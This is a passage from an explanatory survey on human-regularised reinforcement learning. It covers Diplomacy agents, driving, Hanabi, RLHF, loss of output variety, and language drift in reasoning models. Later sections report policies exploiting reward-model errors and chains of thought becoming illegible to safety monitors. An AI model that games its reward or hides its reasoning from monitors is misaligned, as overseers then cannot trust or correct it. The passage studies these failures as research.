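Suppose people choose one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rarer action earns two percentage points more. With λ = 0.1, piKL plays the rarer action 23% of the time, close to the human rate. This rises to 65% with λ = 0.01 and almost 100% with λ = 0.001. Like β, λ sets where the policy falls between the clone (large λ) and a pure maximiser (small λ).

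Jacob and colleagues measured how often piKL predicted the orders in 226 human games and how well it scored against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the program stronger, at least against opponents that imitated people.

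### Diplodocus

In the original piKL, λ is a single fixed number. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an extension, DiL-piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in every round of the search, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. High values represent players who stick closely to common human patterns, and low values represent players who mostly calculate. The program itself then plays with λ = 0.0001, so it allows for human habits in others while playing almost entirely for score. On the first turn it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

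They also ran this search inside self-play, so that the program's networks learned from its results, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout. They called the resulting program Diplodocus and trained two versions, which they compared with several others:

| Agent | How it trained | Score against programs | Score against people | Elo rank (of 43) |
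|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| DNVI-NPU | Like DNVI, but the human clone kept proposing the moves in training games | 20% | did not play | – |
| BRBot | Best response to the clone: it maximised its score against six players who followed the clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
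| DNVI | Self-play without a penalty, starting from human imitation | 15% | did not play | – |
| DORA | Self-play without a penalty, starting from random weights | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores against programs have a standard error of one point, so Diplodocus's lead there is not due to chance. But the choice of opponents probably helped. Five of the eight programs in the pool also used DiL-piKL, so they played much as Diplodocus's design assumes other players will.

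The games against people are a fairer test. In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one program. Each of the four programs played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The Elo ranking adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the starting country, and covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

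Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are large. Diplodocus-High's 27% has a standard error of four points, and the person ranked second averaged 25% over just 13 games, with a standard error of six. The tournament doesn't show whether Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. There is much stronger evidence that Diplodocus-High is better than DORA, because the gap between them is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a program benefits from learning how people play, and weaker evidence that piKL is the best way to use that knowledge.

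Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest program, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about which version was better. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was very strong or exceptional, and the third called it "very weak". They criticised DORA for picking too many fights and misjudging how people would react. They also criticised it for tactical blunders, so unfamiliar conventions may not explain all of its poor results. BRBot often offered support that made no sense to its neighbours.

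### What happened during training

DNVI scored low even though it began with a policy cloned from people. Bakhtin and colleagues measured two things as the programs trained: their score against six copies of HedgeBot, a search program based on human imitation, and how often their policies correctly predicted the orders in about 630 human games kept out of the clone's training data. DNVI became worse at predicting people as training went on, and DORA also moved away from human play. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its accuracy stayed high, and it finished far ahead of DNVI and DORA on both measures.

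Jacob and colleagues had found something similar in the earlier programs. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. The 2021 version of DNVI-NPU, which began by imitating humans and had some protection against drift, predicted 37.8%.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that RL without a penalty tends to stay near the model it starts from. The likely difference is that their tasks stayed the same during training, whereas in self-play the partners are copies of the learner. When the learner adopts a new habit, its partners soon do too. The new habit can then get as much reward as the human one, so the reward doesn't push the group back towards human play.

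Later Diplomacy programs kept the idea. Cicero, which Meta built for the version of the game with messages, used a variant of piKL. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model towards the policy that piKL computes. The fine-tuned model beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy with about 1.5% as much training data, which they estimated from the computing hardware used.

### Driving

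Road traffic also depends on shared conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They added a KL penalty for diverging from a policy cloned from only 30 minutes of human driving. They then tested each car in recorded human traffic and counted the collisions it caused.

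The car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios without the penalty and 0.7% with it. A leading imitation model, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6%. The penalised cars also rushed less, taking 64 time steps on average to finish instead of 38, and they left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. With the penalty, the share of collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

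The penalised cars were the safest but not the most human-like. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the penalty raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, while the imitation model scored 0.755. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, found the same order with a different anchor. Plain self-play scored 0.710, self-play tied to a large model of human driving scored 0.741, and the best imitator scored 0.766.

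None of these cars has driven among real people. The recorded vehicles in the collision test follow fixed paths, so the test shows whether a car fits in with what people did, but not how people would respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their cars caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases on 200 especially difficult scenarios.

### Good partners and good imitators

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of piKL with human partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Expert players alternated between two programs, averaging 22.23 points out of 25 with the piKL program and 21.21 with a plain best response to a human clone. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.097).

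Human data may not be necessary for cooperating well with people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) paired several programs with stand-ins for human players, which they had trained on more than 100,000 human games. The best partner in two-player Hanabi was off-belief learning, a method designed for play with unfamiliar partners, which averaged 21.04 points without using any human games. RL with a KL penalty towards a clone trained on only 1,858 human games averaged 12.76. Half an hour of driving data was enough to train a useful anchor, but this small sample of Hanabi games was not, perhaps because expert Hanabi players use an elaborate system of hints.

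The same comparison shows that playing well with people is different from playing like them. Off-belief learning was worse at predicting human moves than the penalised program, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.33 against 0.96. Of the programs limited to the small sample, the clone was the best predictor, with a loss of 0.86. It was also the worst partner, averaging 2.12 points, because a clone plays badly in situations its data do not cover and a Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

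## Chat models trained on human approval

A Diplomacy program needs to understand people because they decide whether its plans succeed. A chat model trained by RLHF depends on people more directly, since their judgements supply the reward. Maximising their approval would still move the model away from what people typically write, even with careful raters and flawless training, because people often prefer answers that they would not have written themselves.

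### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and raters choose between pairs of its answers. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The rater prefers a polite apology with a new deadline to the advice that professors "have to deal with it".

The reward model that learns from these choices is often a language model altered to output a single number. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ as 1 / (1 + exp[r(y′) − r(y)]), where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. RL then trains the chat model to increase its expected score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

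Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. It uses the earlier result that, for the policy that maximises the penalised reward, an answer's reward equals β · ln[π*(y)/p(y)] plus a constant. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and train the policy to predict the raters' choices.

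Either method can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the example with three answers, suppose that raters like A and B equally but prefer C to either one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores C higher than A or B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. People write C only 10% of the time, but with β = 0.1 the penalised optimum multiplies C's weight by 58 and gives C 87% of the time.

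### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model only approximates the raters, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. The classic measurements of this are in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to avoid the cost of human ratings. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

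They optimised in two ways, by RL and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, and its KL divergence from the original policy has an exact formula. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For ordinary answers, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n answers could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL is the average of ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so

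KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. With n = 1,000 it is still only 5.9.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, which they called d:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The starting policy scores zero, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL is four times as large. If the peak came at n = 100, the gold score would return to zero at about five million answers per prompt. RL reaches large distances much more easily. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

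The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

Simple random error in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, quality would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors were probably worse among the unusual answers that optimisation selects. A KL penalty did not fix this. It acted like stopping the training early, and the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting model was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend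 on their training settings.

Before optimisation, the GPT-3 models had trained on demonstrations written by people, so d roughly measures how far a model has moved from imitating them. As a model's writing becomes less like the demonstrators', its score from the simulated raters rises to a peak and then falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. The RL formula fits their results too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

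Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the useful distance, which the 2022 study had left unclear. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which supports twice the KL but only about 41% more gain. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

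### Repetitive answers

Distribution collapse can happen even when the reward is sound, so a model can lose variety long before its reward model fails. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also have a "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text, and report finding it in preference datasets. Training on such ratings would push a model towards the most conventional answers.

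The best-known study of repetition in chat models is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real users and had each model answer each one 50 times. They used a separate model to convert the answers into vectors representing their meaning, then calculated how similar the answers were. Across the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

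For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers. They describe this only as a guide to the scale, and it makes the repetition look worse than it is, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

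It is still unclear whether the models are more repetitive than people, because neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one online but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

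### Which stage of training narrows the output

To connect the loss of variety to post-training, researchers need to compare models that share the same pretraining. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with versions after SFT, after DPO, and after DPO and RL, and with Meta's own chat model. In one test, the model chose one of seven hiding places and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape 86% of the time. The large base model escaped 75.5% of the time, the SFT version 53.1%, the DPO version 34.9% and the version with RL 33.2%. SFT and DPO each lowered the escape rate substantially, while the final RL stage lowered it only slightly.

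When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a stronger effect, with chat models picking the same option more than 94% of the time when the prompt called for each option to be equally likely. These failures of randomness don't necessarily make a model less human-like. People also favour 7 and, like the post-trained models, avoid repeating numbers in a sequence.

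In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly documented Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
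|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, with RL applied directly to the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from SFT, before any preference training. Only two other models wrote Think's SFT data, which had about 2.3 million examples. Instruct's SFT started from the already narrowed Think model but drew on more sources and restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data largely determines where the loss occurs. Earlier reward training may still have contributed, because one of the two models that wrote Think's examples, DeepSeek's R1, was itself trained for reward.

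The small loss in RL-Zero shows that reward training need not reduce a model's variety on every kind of task. But RL-Zero's rewards covered only some kinds of task and gave no particular signal for creative writing, where its variety hardly changed. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the reward did apply, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety in the RL stage alone.

The evidence on human feedback itself is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which RLHF made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of its responses to instructions. The DPO results for Olmo are only indirect evidence about human raters, because GPT models judged some of the pairs.

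Researchers also disagree about which part of the training objective causes the collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The example with three answers supports the second view, because the pure maximiser has no penalty and still always answers C. But the penalty both rewards variety and discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. A single β controls both effects, so a developer who lowers it to get more reward also weakens the incentive for variety. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes weighting the two separately.

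### Overused words and grammar

Post-training also changes models' style, and here researchers do have human text to compare with. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with what the original author had written next.

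GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows", 5.3 times as often as the human writers did. It used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often, and the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned versions, so pretraining data cannot explain most of the difference. But instruction tuning can include both SFT and preference training, and Reinhart and colleagues could not determine which caused the difference because the companies had not published the details.

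Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the role of human feedback. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

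This comparison again mixes SFT with preference training, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment with raters. They prepared 30 pairs of abstracts matched for length and content. In each pair, one abstract contained more of the words that the tuned model favours. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

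A preference this slight could be enough to cause word overuse. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.10, and with β = 0.05 the penalised optimum would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about seven. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.01) suggests, because that test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, gives the same average with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the average is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. In pairs where the word-rich abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. The experiment makes human feedback a plausible cause of word overuse but does not establish that it is one.

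Chat models overuse certain words in other languages too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), by Juzek, compares GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles with the originals. In the English sample, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the human writers used it 16 times. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to a summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). If raters' preferences are the cause, feedback given mostly in English may also shape a model's choice of words in other languages.

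### Users' preferences and restoring variety

Users may well prefer the narrower output. Someone who asks for a story usually reads only one, and doesn't see how similar the next would have been. In the Olmo study, the final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety in stories, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among correct answers.

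Human judges also seem to value other qualities above originality. West and Potts held small poetry contests on four topics between the base model and two post-trained versions. Judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but preferred it overall on only one. Across the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This supports the case for narrower output when each reader wants one agreeable poem, but it matters less to someone who wants many different ideas. Raters' tastes may also differ from those of users, many of whom complain about words like "delve".

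Where variety matters, further SFT on human answers can restore it. To test this, Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the rate for a model by the rate for people. In the 60/30/10 example, two people agree 46% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 2.2. The researchers trained four small chat models on human responses to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. In a similar experiment with computer programs, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

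They also proved that the gap between the model's and people's chances of agreement is at most the square root of KL(p‖π), the divergence that imitation training reduces. But a small gap does not guarantee a small divergence. If a model answered A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, two of its answers would match as often as two people's do, but its most common answer would differ from theirs. The method also needs genuine human answers to the kind of question the model will face, and Schaeffer and colleagues' failed attempt to collect metaphors suggests that such answers are becoming harder to find.

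## Reasoning models whose language moves away from ours

In RLHF, the reward comes from people who have read the model's text, but RLVR needs only an automatic check of the model's answer. Before giving that answer, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long. Researchers have found mixed languages, odd phrasing and sometimes gibberish in reasoning learned this way, a change they call language drift. It matters for safety because developers read the chain of thought, or use another model to check it, to find out what a model intends to do.

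### A reward that covers only the answer

For a question with one right answer, the expected reward is

expected reward = Σ π(z) · π(right answer | z)

Here z is a chain of thought, π(z) is the probability that the model writes it, and π(right answer | z) is the probability that the right answer follows. A chain affects the reward only through how often it leads to the right answer. If a clear chain and a garbled one each succeed 80% of the time, every mixture of the two gives an average reward of 0.8. In SFT, by contrast, every token of the reasoning counts towards the loss, so any departure from the wording of the examples increases it.

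RLVR still changes the wording, because GRPO gives every token of an output the same credit. Rewarding a correct answer makes all the text before it more likely, including phrases that contributed nothing. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an early warning that more RL might make reasoning illegible, points out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training the answer to score well with a preference model could therefore change the reasoning too.

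### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example of reasoning learned almost entirely from such a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company skipped SFT and applied RL directly to a base model because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Neither depended on what the reasoning said. The researchers used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, and they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run.

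R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. These habits are easy enough to follow, but much of the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

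Switching languages is not clearly inhuman, since bilingual people do it too, as Sullivan and Koller (2026) note in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. R1-Zero's base model had also trained heavily on both languages. But switching makes the reasoning harder to read for anyone who knows only one of them.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first used SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. During RL, it added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. For an English question, a chain with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words would score 0.9.

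To test how this reward affected performance, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. The model's language became steadily less consistent without the reward and stayed consistent with it. With the reward, performance in mathematics was comparable and performance in coding fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the result more readable. The loss was small, at least for this one small model, but the reward is also easy to earn, since a meaningless string of English words would get full marks.

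### Theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller set out to prove what each kind of training allows. They define a model's language drift as the KL divergence from people to the model, averaged over prompts:

drift = average over prompts of KL(p‖π)

In this formula, p gives the probability that a person would write a given chain of thought and answer. Nobody can compute p, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that texts have a maximum length, and that people, models and the SFT data all give every possible text a nonzero probability. An SFT run is any sequence of policies whose cross-entropy loss on the SFT data never rises, and an RLVR run is any sequence whose expected reward never falls.

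Under these definitions, RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine a policy that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. They mix this policy with the starting model, which gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model, so it counts as a valid RLVR run. But every other text has only 1/(n + 1) of its former probability, which adds about ln(n + 1) nats of drift, and this amount grows without limit as n increases.

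SFT limits how far a model's language can drift from ours. The SFT data distribution gives every human text some probability, so a model that gave any of those texts zero probability would have an infinite loss. Since the loss cannot rise above its starting value, the drift stays finite.

Their other theorem is that, for any cap a developer puts on drift during RLVR, some higher cap permits more expected reward. A policy with the highest possible reward always gives the right answer, whereas people sometimes give a wrong one, so its drift is infinite. The best policy under a finite cap therefore earns less than the maximum reward. Mixing in a little of the perfect policy would raise its reward but also take it over the cap. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't restrict drift without restricting reward, and suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's language reward hurt performance.

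### What the theorems do not show

Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but does not by itself cause it, and that an SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Their proof jumps from the starting model to a mixture with the strangest possible reasoning. Real training cannot make that jump, because it can only reinforce outputs the model has already sampled.

The limit for SFT is also less reassuring than it sounds. It grows with the probability that people write a text divided by that text's probability in the SFT data, taken at its largest over all possible texts. For texts hundreds of tokens long, this ratio could be enormous. And if the SFT examples come from a model whose own language has drifted, a model trained on them will learn that drift.

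More basically, the definition does not measure legibility. Suppose 90% of people solve a word problem correctly and the other 10% make a mistake. A model could learn to write what the successful people write, in the same words and the same proportions. Its drift would be infinite because it never makes the mistake, even though every chain of thought would be ordinary English.

It is possible to work out how much drift the theorem really requires. For a single question that a share h of people answer correctly, the least drift that allows a model an accuracy of a (where a is above h) is

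least drift = h · ln(h/a) + (1 − h) · ln[(1 − h)/(1 − a)]

A model reaches this minimum by keeping human wording and changing only how often it is right. If 90% of people get the answer, 99.9% accuracy needs 0.37 nats of drift. The drift needed becomes infinite only at exactly 100% accuracy, so a cap on drift could reduce accuracy very little on a question like this. If only 1% of people get the answer, 99.9% accuracy needs 6.8 nats. That is a large drift, but the model could reach it by writing what the successful 1% write.

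Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept people's mistaken reasoning on a hard problem but attached right answers to it, the words would no longer mean what they used to. That is true, but the model could also switch to sound reasoning in plain language, which their definition also counts as drift.

Drift under this definition can also be low when much of a model's text is unreadable. If a model writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half, its drift is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the formula measures how much less likely human text has become (here, half as likely) and not what has replaced it. KL divergence with the policy first would be very large for this model, since people almost never write the gibberish.

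### An experiment with three small models

Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift happens in practice by training small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with SFT on the solutions and five times with RLVR using a reward for the final answer, with different random seeds. GSM8K is easy for current systems, but models this weak can stand in for stronger models facing a new kind of problem.

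They tested how well other models could follow the reasoning, because drift itself is impossible to compute. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length. Three small chat models received the text before the cut, but not the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

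| Model | Base accuracy | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The legibility gap is the RLVR score minus the SFT score, measured as the area under the curve across the cutting points. A negative number means readers found the RLVR reasoning harder to follow. The last column compares versions of the models with similar accuracy, because a better model might write clearer reasoning. The base accuracy includes questions where the model gave the right answer and then invented new questions until it ran out of space.

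That habit explains much of Qwen's improvement, since about two thirds of its gain from RLVR came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems beforehand, so they had more to learn, and their reasoning, unlike Qwen's, became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller explain drift as a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When a model already has the skill, RLVR mostly makes its existing good answers more frequent, and its language changes little.

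This fits the results, but the contrast depends on a single exception among only three models. Qwen also differs from the other two in size and pretraining, and either could affect how it writes.

The test has weaknesses too. Cutting a chain by its length penalises reasoning that states the facts before it calculates, even when every sentence is clear. Some of the published RLVR examples reason this way. In a problem about DVD sales, the Llama model trained by RLVR first states how many customers there are and how many bought one DVD, while the SFT version starts multiplying at once. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed). A wrong guess from a partial chain could come from a problem with either, and no people took part in the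 test.

The examples suggest the drift was real but mild. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The RLVR model called the $100 the cost of the dog, but it subtracted the discount and gave the right price for the grooming, $70. A reader can still see what it did. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that frontier models have produced much worse reasoning. They reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation group METR, that contains stray quotation marks and the unexplained phrase "Ear illusions". They also cite a study by Jose (2025) in which removing the illegible parts of such reasoning made models perform considerably worse, so at least some of the strange text seems to help the model that writes it.

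In another round of tests, the readers were copies of the same model, trained the same way from different seeds. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained by RLVR followed each other's reasoning less well than the SFT copies did (gaps of −0.17 and −0.09). Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, so even a monitor trained on the same problems might not understand a model's reasoning. The results only partly support this. The gaps were larger for outside readers (−0.24 and −0.17), so the RLVR reasoning may simply have been harder for everyone to follow.

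They have not yet tested the theorem about capping drift. To test it, they would need to train models under different caps and measure how much reward each one loses.

### How this fits with RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to stay close to its starting model even without a KL penalty. The mathematics behind RL's Razor also predicts larger changes on harder tasks, so Sullivan and Koller's results do not necessarily contradict that finding.

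Shenfeld and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, the perfect-scoring policy nearest to the starting model is the one obtained by sampling repeatedly from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/s), where s is the starting model's success rate. A model that succeeds half the time therefore has to move at least 0.69 nats to become perfect, and one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has to move at least 4.6 nats.

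They also prove that RL finds this nearest policy under ideal conditions, though they note that real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. On a set of science questions, two methods that learn from the model's own outputs changed the model less than two that learn from fixed examples, for the same gain in accuracy. It made no difference whether the methods also learned from wrong answers.

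The two studies hardly conflict where they overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model for all their language experiments, and Qwen2.5 was the family in which Sullivan and Koller found no extra drift. The studies also measured different distances. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a model moved from its starting point, not how far it was from people. Their SFT examples came from DeepSeek's R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, so SFT pulled the model towards another model's style. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, SFT pulled the models towards the solutions supplied with GSM8K. It isn't surprising that SFT seemed more disruptive in one study and more legible in the other.

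Neither study settles what happens in the largest models. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between distance and forgetting remains unknown at that scale, and Sullivan and Koller had the computing resources to study only small models.

### Answers that are harder to read

Most users see a model's answers rather than its full chain of thought, and many complain that the answers have also become harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading.

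| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before the verb, and an optional signpost is missing |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the subject to predict what kind of verb will follow |
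| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long dependencies | A subject many words away from its verb | The reader has to remember the first word until the second arrives |
| Rare word combinations | "verified red" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |

The study covered nine frontier or near-frontier models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, fixed bugs in five software projects and wrote 70 school essays. Five smaller models from the Llama and Olmo families did some of the same tasks.

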